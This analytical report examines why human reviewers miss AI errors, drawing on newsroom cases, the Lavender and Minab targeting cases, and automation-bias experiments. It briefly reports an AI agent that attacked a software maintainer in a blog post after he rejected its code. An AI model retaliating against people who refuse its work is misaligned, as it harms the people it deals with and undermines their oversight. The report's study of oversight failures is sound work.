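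Reviewers can't catch an error if they lack any one of time, evidence, skill or power. For example, an experienced analyst with plenty of time cannot recognise a decoy from its coordinates alone. But reviewers who have all four sometimes don't look for errors, as happened in two newsrooms.

### Invented books and invented quotations

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, ten of which did not exist. One was a climate novel called *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly by Isabel Allende. Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer who compiled the list, told the news site 404 Media that he sometimes used AI for background and always checked the material, but had not this time.

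The Sun-Times had bought the supplement from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst, and at least one other newspaper printed it too. Buscaglia could have caught the error, and so could an editor at King Features or the Sun-Times. Nobody in the Sun-Times newsroom reviewed the supplement, because the paper assumed that a supplier owned by a newspaper publisher had already edited it. Politico's tools also went unreviewed, but the Sun-Times believed somebody else had done the review.

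None of the four signs really explains the failure. Looking up a title in a library catalogue takes perhaps 30 seconds, so checking the whole list would have taken under eight minutes. The check required no special skill, and Buscaglia could have dropped any title he couldn't find. He had a long supplement to fill and may have been short of time, but he probably had enough for this check. The Sun-Times apologised, removed the supplement from its digital edition and said its own editors would review such material in future. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia.

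In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library. An AI agent had attacked him in a blog post after he rejected its code. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised for publishing quotations that an AI tool had fabricated.

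Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, said he had been working while ill. He had tried to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog with one AI tool and, when that failed, had put the text into ChatGPT. He ended up with paraphrases, which he used as quotations without checking them against the blog.

Edwards could have searched the blog for each quotation in seconds. An editor at Ars Technica would have had less reason to suspect an error, because the quotations were plausible and attributed to a man who had written about the subject. Editors usually trust reporters to copy quotations correctly, which is reasonable when a reporter copies from a web page. It is less reasonable when software has rewritten the words first, and an editor may not know that it has. Ars Technica already barred unlabelled AI-generated material, so a new ban would have added little. A rule requiring reporters to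 attach the source passage to every quotation would have been more useful.

In 2026, The New York Times made a less visible error when it printed a freelancer's book review that was written with the help of AI and reused text from a review in *The Guardian*. An editor could have read both the book and the freelancer's review and still missed the copying, because only a comparison with the *Guardian* review could reveal it. Plagiarism software makes that kind of comparison faster than any editor.

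### Twenty seconds for a name

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts of a system called Lavender from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers had permission to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human apart from "a stamp of approval".

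The officers said they mainly used the 20 seconds to make sure the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender was right about 90% of the time.

Suppose the software wrongly marks 100 people, ten of whom are women. An officer who checks only the person's sex will remove the ten women and approve the 90 men. One of those men might have bought a phone that once belonged to a militant, which is one of the mistakes the officers described. Somebody would have to check when the phone changed hands to find that out.

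If the officers' account is accurate, their review was nominal for almost every error that mattered, because they had too little time and did not have to look at the evidence. The number of names may not have forced them to hurry. One officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. The officers described pressure from above to produce more targets, which suggests that commanders could have allowed longer checks but chose not to. This pressure also makes it harder for an officer to refuse a target.

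The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that Lavender existed and that a human step followed its use, but they disagree about what the tool produced and what people did in that step.

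Some evidence has emerged since. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find people who resembled known Hamas members. His account makes the army's description of its technology look incomplete, although he also said that people made the decisions. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike, a limit close to the one +972's sources had described. The army acknowledged its rules had changed but maintained that they were lawful.

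Neither report establishes how long officers looked at each name. The 20-second figure still seems to depend on anonymous testimony, and no public investigation appears to have traced a particular mistaken strike through Lavender to the person who approved it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by the Los Angeles Times. Much of it comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

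Reports of the death toll differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A March Washington Post report, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), attributes a toll of at least 175 to Iranian state media. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites the same media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) instead gives 168 as the total for children and adults, citing UN and Iranian officials. Some reports may have confused the number of children killed with the total.

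The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by 2016 or 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The US target database still classified the site as military.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains that database, which contains thousands of sites. Each site has a number and an agency that must keep its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the changes in a system with no connection to the main database, so they never reached the entry that targeting staff used.

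The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have included the wall and the soccer pitch, so either the images were older or the officials did not recognise what they were looking at.

### The last chances to catch it

Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks wrong, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Military experts told him it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this before the Minab strike. He writes that reviewers with outdated information and no older image to compare would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

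CNN's later reporting makes that harder to accept, at least for the senior officers. Cohen's sources said the databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. They said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway, and two gave the reason as "expediency". If this is correct, the commanders had the authority to refuse and a good reason to ask for a new image, so their failure was different from routinely approving whatever they were sent.

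It is also unclear who gave final approval to target the school. The Post's source said that such approval usually comes from a three-star officer, or from someone more senior if the target is sensitive.

The military's civilian-harm specialists did not look at the site. They map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways of attacking it. Their review was routine in recent years but not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials cited by Bloomberg blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of the planning, though it is uncertain whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

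| Sign of nominal review | What sources report about Minab |
|---|---|
| No time | The White House's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets. But the site had been a school for years. |
| No access to the evidence | The 2019 note was in a separate system. Commercial satellite images and online references to the school were available. |
| No skill to judge it | Image specialists existed, but few civilian-harm specialists remained. |
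| No power to refuse | Unclear for junior staff. Senior commanders could refuse. |

A better last check would probably have caught the error. Suppose 200 targets on a list of 1,000 had outdated intelligence, and staff needed 15 minutes for each one to open a recent satellite image, compare it with an old one and search online for the buildings. Six or seven people could have checked all 200 in a day. These hypothetical figures exclude the time needed to obtain new images, but staff can obtain images of fixed buildings in advance.

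Correcting the database in 2019 would have been better still, because the site might then never have appeared on a list that somebody had to check in a hurry.

### Whether AI had a role

Officials told Bloomberg that the site entered Palantir's Maven Smart System with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven reportedly cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

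The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if Maven worked as designed but its users believed it did more. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. The function has reportedly caught some anomalies, which suggests that software could have helped to prevent the strike.

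No published evidence shows that AI mistook the school for a military building. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists and analyse satellite images. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. A US Army officer reached a similar conclusion in a Global Security Review opinion piece, *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), but warned that reviewers may increasingly confirm a model's logic instead of challenging it. CBS News could not verify whether anyone had used Anthropic's model Claude in the strike.

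The United States has also made terrible targeting mistakes without any suggestion that AI was to blame. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites an August 2021 drone strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its target.

Defense One (2026) argues that the Minab strike showed Maven moving the targeting process faster than people can validate its steps. This plausibly describes the final days, but speed does not explain why the database had been wrong for about a decade. Staff working at half the pace might have approved the same entry. Faster software made the last check more important because many old entries could become strikes on the same morning.

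### What investigators have found so far

Satellite images from several sources show that the school was separate from the base, and two early American reviews indicated that the United States was responsible for the strike. The 2019 note, the bypassed warnings and the reliance on Maven are much less well established. They are claims by unnamed officials, though some of those officials took part in the inquiry.

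A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding, but lawyers could use it in an international court.

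The Pentagon has published much less. An officer from outside Centcom submitted an initial investigation report in April, but Centcom had not released it by July. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that stage and had taken longer because the failures went back years.

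In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. It is unclear whether they have released it since. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth whether Maven identified the school as a target and, if so, whether "a human" verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. The second question has no good public answer without the report, because several people apparently approved the target but nobody outside the inquiry knows what each of them looked at.

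### A thousand targets a day

Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery's figure of roughly a thousand potential targets a day is an outside estimate. He works at a think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, and CBS News gave no official count to support his figure. He also said US forces were striking most of these targets. Retired General Michael Kurilla's similar figure, reported by Lyngaas, was the capacity of the system he helped build.

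US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March the total was 5,500, according to Centcom figures in the Post's report, an average of about 460 a day over 12 days. "A thousand a day" therefore describes the opening assault and the system's capacity better than an average day of strikes. Staff may well have considered more targets each day than US forces hit, but nobody has published that number.

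Even the correct daily figure would not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school. Staff had chosen such fixed sites in advance, some years earlier, so they could spread the review over more than one day. But hundreds of locations were added to the target set in the last weeks before the war, and the Post's sources did not know whether the school was one of them.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held the hearing announced in its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The pace of targeting was a main subject. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned that the person approving a target may lack the information,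 time or ability to challenge it, and these problems are nearly the same as the signs of nominal review.

The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research organisations and a university. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, whose staff could have described what a reviewer sees on the screen.

### Where each error could have been stopped

| Case | Where the error entered | Could a better last check have caught it? | Was AI the cause? |
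|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Sun-Times | In the research for the list | Yes, by looking up the titles | Yes, it invented the books |
| Ars Technica | When a reporter used paraphrases as quotations | Yes, by searching the blog | Partly, it changed the words |
| Lavender, as the officers describe it | In the data and the method that marked a person | Sometimes, with more time and the original intelligence | Alleged, and the army denies it |
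| Minab | In a database entry that nobody corrected | Probably, by opening a recent image | Not established |

In the newsroom cases, people failed to catch errors that AI had produced, and a rule requiring a human to check the AI's output would have applied directly to the reading list. At Minab, people seem to have made the error, and some of them expected AI to catch it. The rule would have helped there only if the reviewer had also checked the information that went into the software.

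The reviewers in both settings also relied on checks they had not seen. The Sun-Times assumed that King Features had edited the supplement, and some Centcom staff assumed that Maven would detect stale intelligence. A record of what each person examined, such as "compared with a satellite image from January", would show the next reviewer what nobody has checked yet.

A last check is also more useful when the error is easy to see once someone opens the right source. This was true of the book titles, Shambaugh's quotations and the soccer pitch in Minab. A man whom software has wrongly linked to a militant through an old phone is much harder to clear, because the reviewer has to understand why the software marked him and find evidence against the link. Twenty seconds would be too short for that, even if the officer had every relevant file open.

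## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Cases like the invented books and the Minab strike show that reviewers can miss errors, but not how often, because nobody counts the errors reviewers catch or miss in routine work. Experimenters can count them because they know which AI outputs are wrong. Most of their participants have been students or members of the public doing short tasks, so the results apply only partly to editors, analysts and commanders.

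### An assistant that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School working paper by Shaw and Nave (2026), reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each person answered questions with an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

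In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone. Another 238 could choose to open a chatbot, GPT-4o, beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants did not have to accept its answer.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
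| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chat for slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer 80% of the time. Their detection rate, the share of errors that a reviewer finds, was therefore about 20%.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who worked alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. An editor may therefore feel sure about a piece of AI text without having checked it well.

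The results probably exaggerate how often an editor would miss an error in a summary, for two reasons. The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment were ones people tend to give anyway, so they didn't look odd. An error such as placing Paris in Germany would be much easier to catch. Participants also had no document to compare the answer with, whereas an editor can open the original article. The experiment is closer to the situation of a reporter who asks a chatbot a research question and has to work out the answer to check it.

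### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Kahn, who warned in an essay that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, has also run experiments on automation bias, using a task closer to an intelligence analyst's work. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten pictures in which part of the aircraft was hard or impossible to see, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively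 tested or still being tested.

People changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for those with a middling background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

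Participants with above-average general trust in AI switched more often when the researchers described the algorithm as extensively tested. Those with below-average trust paid much less attention to that description.

Someone who switches to correct advice has used it well, so the curve shows how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked at the mistakes separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, when participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians.

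These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which is a sensible use of that information.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this may mostly reflect how they counted rather than severe distrust of AI. They analysed 516 trials, close to the 524 or so expected if 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in four-ninths of them. They therefore seem to have included trials in which the cadet already had the right answer, where keeping it meant agreeing with the AI.

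Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment cannot establish this. The cadets volunteered and took the test three years after the civilians. They were also better at the task to begin with. They scored 77% in practice, while the civilians scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The researchers' adjustment should account for some of this.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Experiments with working intelligence analysts or commanders seem to be very rare. The cadets compared wing shapes in a survey and could see the evidence themselves, but a commander approving a strike may see only a summary. The cadets also could not make errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher in an image because the software didn't flag it.

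### Journalists who read the errors aloud

The evidence on journalists is thin too. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they turned news articles into short TikTok videos. An AI tool suggested characters and wrote scripts, which the students could edit, regenerate or ignore. A faculty member acted as editor and recorded what was wrong with the first version of each video.

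The editor traced 11 of 15 major problems and 15 of 19 minor ones to the AI. The major problems required the students to refilm the whole video. The students had read the flawed lines aloud on camera, so they could not have skimmed past them. One script contained the phrase "a little bird told me", a strange way to attribute information in a news report. When asked why they had kept such phrases, students typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists who tried the tool for four weeks also accepted poor suggestions.

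Most of the problems concerned tone, length or clarity, and only a few involved missing or unclear facts. The AI's high share of the errors partly reflects how often the students used the tool, which was for 20 of their 26 videos. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the tool increased the total number of errors. The students were also new to making this kind of video, which may be why they deferred to the tool. They might have been quicker to question an AI-written news report.

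The study supports having a separate editor. The editor caught problems that the students had missed after reading, editing and performing the script, and the second check at Bergens Tidende might similarly catch what the reporter overlooks. But by design, the count excludes any problem that the editor also missed.

### Fluent answers and visible sources

AI text usually reads well even when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave think its fluency and confident tone make people less inclined to examine it. This is plausible, but they did not compare a fluent chatbot with a clumsy one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, suggests that a warm conversational style nudges people to trust the chatbot when they are unsure.

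Giving people the means to check AI output is not enough to ensure that they catch errors. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they check AI output, for example against other websites. People may overstate how often they do this. In *The Decision to Verify*, some participants accepted answers without checking even though they had fact-checking tools, and others asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer. Visiting more outside websites did not make people's answers more accurate.

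The information a reviewer sees first may matter more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged factual claims with various kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. One group saw search results and the evidence the AI had selected, but not its verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, this group judged 79.3% of claims correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without this help. When it was wrong, the group scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some other forms of help improved results more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they did not raise overall accuracy.

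The experiment used only claims for which the AI's confidence in its verdict was fairly low. If the AI judged 60 of 100 such claims correctly, people who saw the evidence would judge about 73 correctly, and people who didn't see it would judge about 67 correctly. That gain is useful, but evidence usually takes longer to read than a verdict.

An editor could use the same approach by reading the relevant passage of a council report before seeing whether the software rated a claim as true. An analyst could look at the satellite image with the software's score of 0.95 hidden.

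Explanations have a more mixed record. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers, and people still followed most of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that overly simple or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that most reduced automation bias made people engage critically with the output and verify it themselves. An analyst can check an explanation like "the vehicle is 12 metres long and has a launch rail" by measuring the vehicle and looking for the rail, but has almost nothing to check in "the vehicle matches known launchers".

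### Time, effort and money

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds to answer each question and another 257 had no time limit. The time limit made people do worse whether or not they used the chatbot.

| Condition | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One question without the chatbot | 46.9% correct | 32.6% correct |
| Regular chatbot users, chatbot right | 80.0% correct | 71.3% correct |
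| Regular chatbot users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% correct | 12.1% correct |

People who opened the chat followed wrong answers about equally often with and without the deadline (72% and 75%). The deadline mainly made it harder to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Across the experiments, people who had consulted a wrong chatbot rejected its answer and found the correct one 20% of the time, but only 6% of the time under time pressure. A hurried reviewer might therefore sense an error and still fail to correct it. The 30-second deadline was longer than the 20 seconds that officers described for Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong.

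The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when doing so took extra effort. People who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. A publishing system with a one-click "approve" button and a five-field rejection form could therefore discourage editors from rejecting bad text. A small change would let them reject it with one click and explain later.

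In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They paid 238 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after every question whether they were right. Another 212 got neither the extra money nor the feedback. Among people who opened the chat, the share who rejected its wrong answers was 42% with the money and feedback and 20% without. Those who got the money and feedback were also slightly more likely to follow the chat's correct answers, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

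Participants who received money and feedback still answered only 45.5% of questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong. They scored 64.2% on the one question they had to answer without it. Access to a wrong chatbot seems to have lowered their accuracy by nearly 19 percentage points.

Small payments are affordable, but immediate feedback is harder to provide at work because somebody has to know the correct answer. If an editor already knew which summaries were wrong, nobody would need to review them. Shaw and Nave also introduced the payments and the feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

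### Rare errors and tired reviewers

People may become less careful when a tool is nearly always right. In a 2016 research review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a tool could therefore lower the share of its errors that reviewers catch, while still reducing the number that get through.

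Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 summaries and editors catch 60 of them, so 40 reach readers. A better version makes 10 errors, but the editors have relaxed and catch 3, so 7 reach readers. Readers are much better off, even though the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 30%.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, but at Bergens Tidende roughly one AI summary in ten needs a fix, and serious mistakes are rarer still. Experiments with realistic error rates therefore require many reviews. If one summary in 200 contains a serious error, participants have to review 10,000 summaries to encounter 50 such errors. Seeding known errors among real outputs reduces that number but also makes errors more common than they are in real work.

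The effect of fatigue is even harder to judge from these experiments. The cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, so their results can't show how well people catch errors in the last hour of a night shift. Shaw and Nave's participants answered only seven questions. None of the experiments tested a limit like Scroll's on the amount of AI-assisted copy that staff review. A good test would compare detection rates at the start and end of a normal shift, with and without the limit.

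### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. *The Decision to Verify* describes this anchoring effect even among participants who had little trust in the chatbot. The obvious remedy is for the reviewer to form a view before seeing the answer.

In the aircraft experiments, everybody made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, and the civilians then followed wrong advice only about 18% of the time, compared with 80% for Shaw and Nave's participants who opened the chat. This comparison is unfair because the tasks were quite different and because people who ask a chatbot for help are probably unsure of the answer. Many of Shaw and Nave's participants never asked. Across all questions for which the chatbot would have been wrong, whether or not participants opened the chat, they followed it about 42% of the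 time. No group in the aircraft experiments saw the advice first, so these experiments cannot measure the benefit of judging first.

How much time it takes to record a view before seeing the software's label depends on the work. For an analyst, who has to look at the image anyway, it adds only seconds. But if the software sends the analyst only images that it has flagged, the analyst already knows what it found. Mixing in some unflagged images would solve this, but the analyst would have more images to examine.

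An editor who formed a full view before checking a summary would have to write another summary. It would take less work to read the article and note its two most important points before opening the summary. This would be a good way to catch omissions, though it would probably miss a wrong date.

Training is another common proposal. The cadets' results are encouraging, but nobody randomly assigned people to take an AI course and compared them with an untrained group. Regular use of AI does not seem to be enough by itself. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who regularly used AI to check facts over-relied on an AI assistant 30.1% of the time, compared with 29.9% for those who had used it only occasionally.

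Practice with criticism may work better. The student journalists' first videos all needed major changes, while three later ones needed none. The editor thought the students had learned to anticipate what the tool would suggest. Progress was uneven, however, and one student's third, fourth and fifth videos all needed major changes. The practice also required weekly meetings with an editor who reviewed every video, which few newsrooms could provide for routine summaries.

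| Remedy | Measured effect | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Showing evidence without a verdict | 79% correct instead of 71% when the AI was right, with no significant change when it was wrong | The reviewer has to read the evidence. |
| Money and immediate feedback | People rejected 42% of wrong answers instead of 20% | Somebody must already know the answers. |
| Training | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice and civilians about 18% | Training may not be the cause. |
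| Judging first | Unknown, as nobody in the aircraft experiments saw the advice first | Cheap for a flagged image, expensive for a long summary. |

### Human alone, AI alone or both

People also make mistakes without AI. Shaw and Nave's participants got more than half of the questions wrong on their own, and people seem to have caused the database error behind the Minab strike. Rejecting a machine's output can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the crew overruled the ship's Aegis system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

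To determine whether a human in the loop is worthwhile, an experiment must compare a human alone, the AI alone and both together, not just count the AI errors people miss. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made this comparison in a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary, so if scores typically vary by ten points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of five points.

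The average combines two opposite effects. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Both together |
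|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

In 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone would make 27 errors, and a person working with the AI would make 31. In 100 bird pictures, adding a person would cut the errors from 27 to ten. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, an editor who has covered the council for ten years would be a useful reviewer of an AI-generated story about it, while a sports editor on the night shift might not be.

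The type of task also mattered. People and AI together did worse than the better of either alone when choosing between fixed options, such as deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher (*g* = −0.27). They did somewhat better on creative tasks, such as writing text (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 results, this could be chance. An editor who can only approve or reject a summary is choosing between fixed options, while one who rewrites it is doing a partly creative task.

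These results mostly predate today's generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall gain or loss from combining people with AI, compared with the better of the two alone. This raised the possibility that the problem was fading.

The researchers' update suggests otherwise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. Both figures also depend on AI agents, which found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at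 each stage.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Results were also better when people and AI did different parts of a task. These are only associations, because studies that used explanations or divided the work may have differed in other ways. Dividing the work still seems sensible for news. Software could compare every figure in a story with the source document, while an editor decides whether the story is fair and worth publishing.

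A reviewer can help and still leave the result worse than the AI's own, as Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows. Suppose the chatbot had been right 90% of the time and people had used it exactly as they did. They would have answered about 67% of the questions correctly, far more than the 46% they managed alone, but they would have scored 90% by copying every answer. (In practice they might have noticed how good it was and used it more.)

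A newsroom would struggle to act on such a result because its editors rarely know that a tool is 90% accurate on today's stories, and someone still has to answer for what the newsroom publishes. The studies also measured many kinds of performance, including speed and quality, and participants often used AI to help with a task instead of reviewing its finished work.

Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. An army might find that software alone makes five mistakes in 100 images, while analysts working with software make eight. If the software's five include a school labelled as a barracks, and the team's eight are all fuel trucks that it recognised as harmless but recorded as the wrong model, the team is the better choice for targeting.

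## How human oversight is tested and measured

Unlike an experimenter, the head of a news desk or a targeting cell does not know in advance which outputs are wrong, and may be tempted to count approvals instead. Approval counts show whether a check took place, but not whether it could have found an error or whether the results improved, which also matter.

### What counts as evidence

| Question | Useful evidence | What remains unknown |
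|---|---|---|
| Did the check take place? | Logs and sign-offs | Whether the reviewer looked at anything except the button |
| Could it have found an error? | The reviewer's time, access to sources, skill and power to refuse | Whether the reviewer did find errors |
| Did results improve? | Errors counted before and after review, and the harm they caused | Whether the next version of the software will fail in the same way |

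A publishing system can log approvals automatically, but a click is weak evidence that someone reviewed the material. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a manager who rubber-stamps the rejection of job applicants whom software has marked red. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked on them. The guidance covers decisions about individuals, not news stories or air strikes, but the same reasoning applies just as well to an editor who approves 40 summaries in ten minutes.

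A better log would list the sources the reviewer opened. The ICO's *Human review* also tells organisations to record each case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. If there are no overrides in 1,000 approvals, a manager should find out whether anyone has been checking the outputs before concluding that the software is excellent.

Whether a reviewer can catch an error depends on the conditions they work under. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (knowing enough to decide well) and self-control among these conditions. An exhausted editor may have the source open and a working "reject" button but lack the self-control to use them.

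In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) break the conditions down into questions an auditor could ask. Do reviewers have the right information, notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly? Can they intervene, and is intervening practical in the circumstances? Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when warning signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems, as happened with the 2019 note about the school in Minab.

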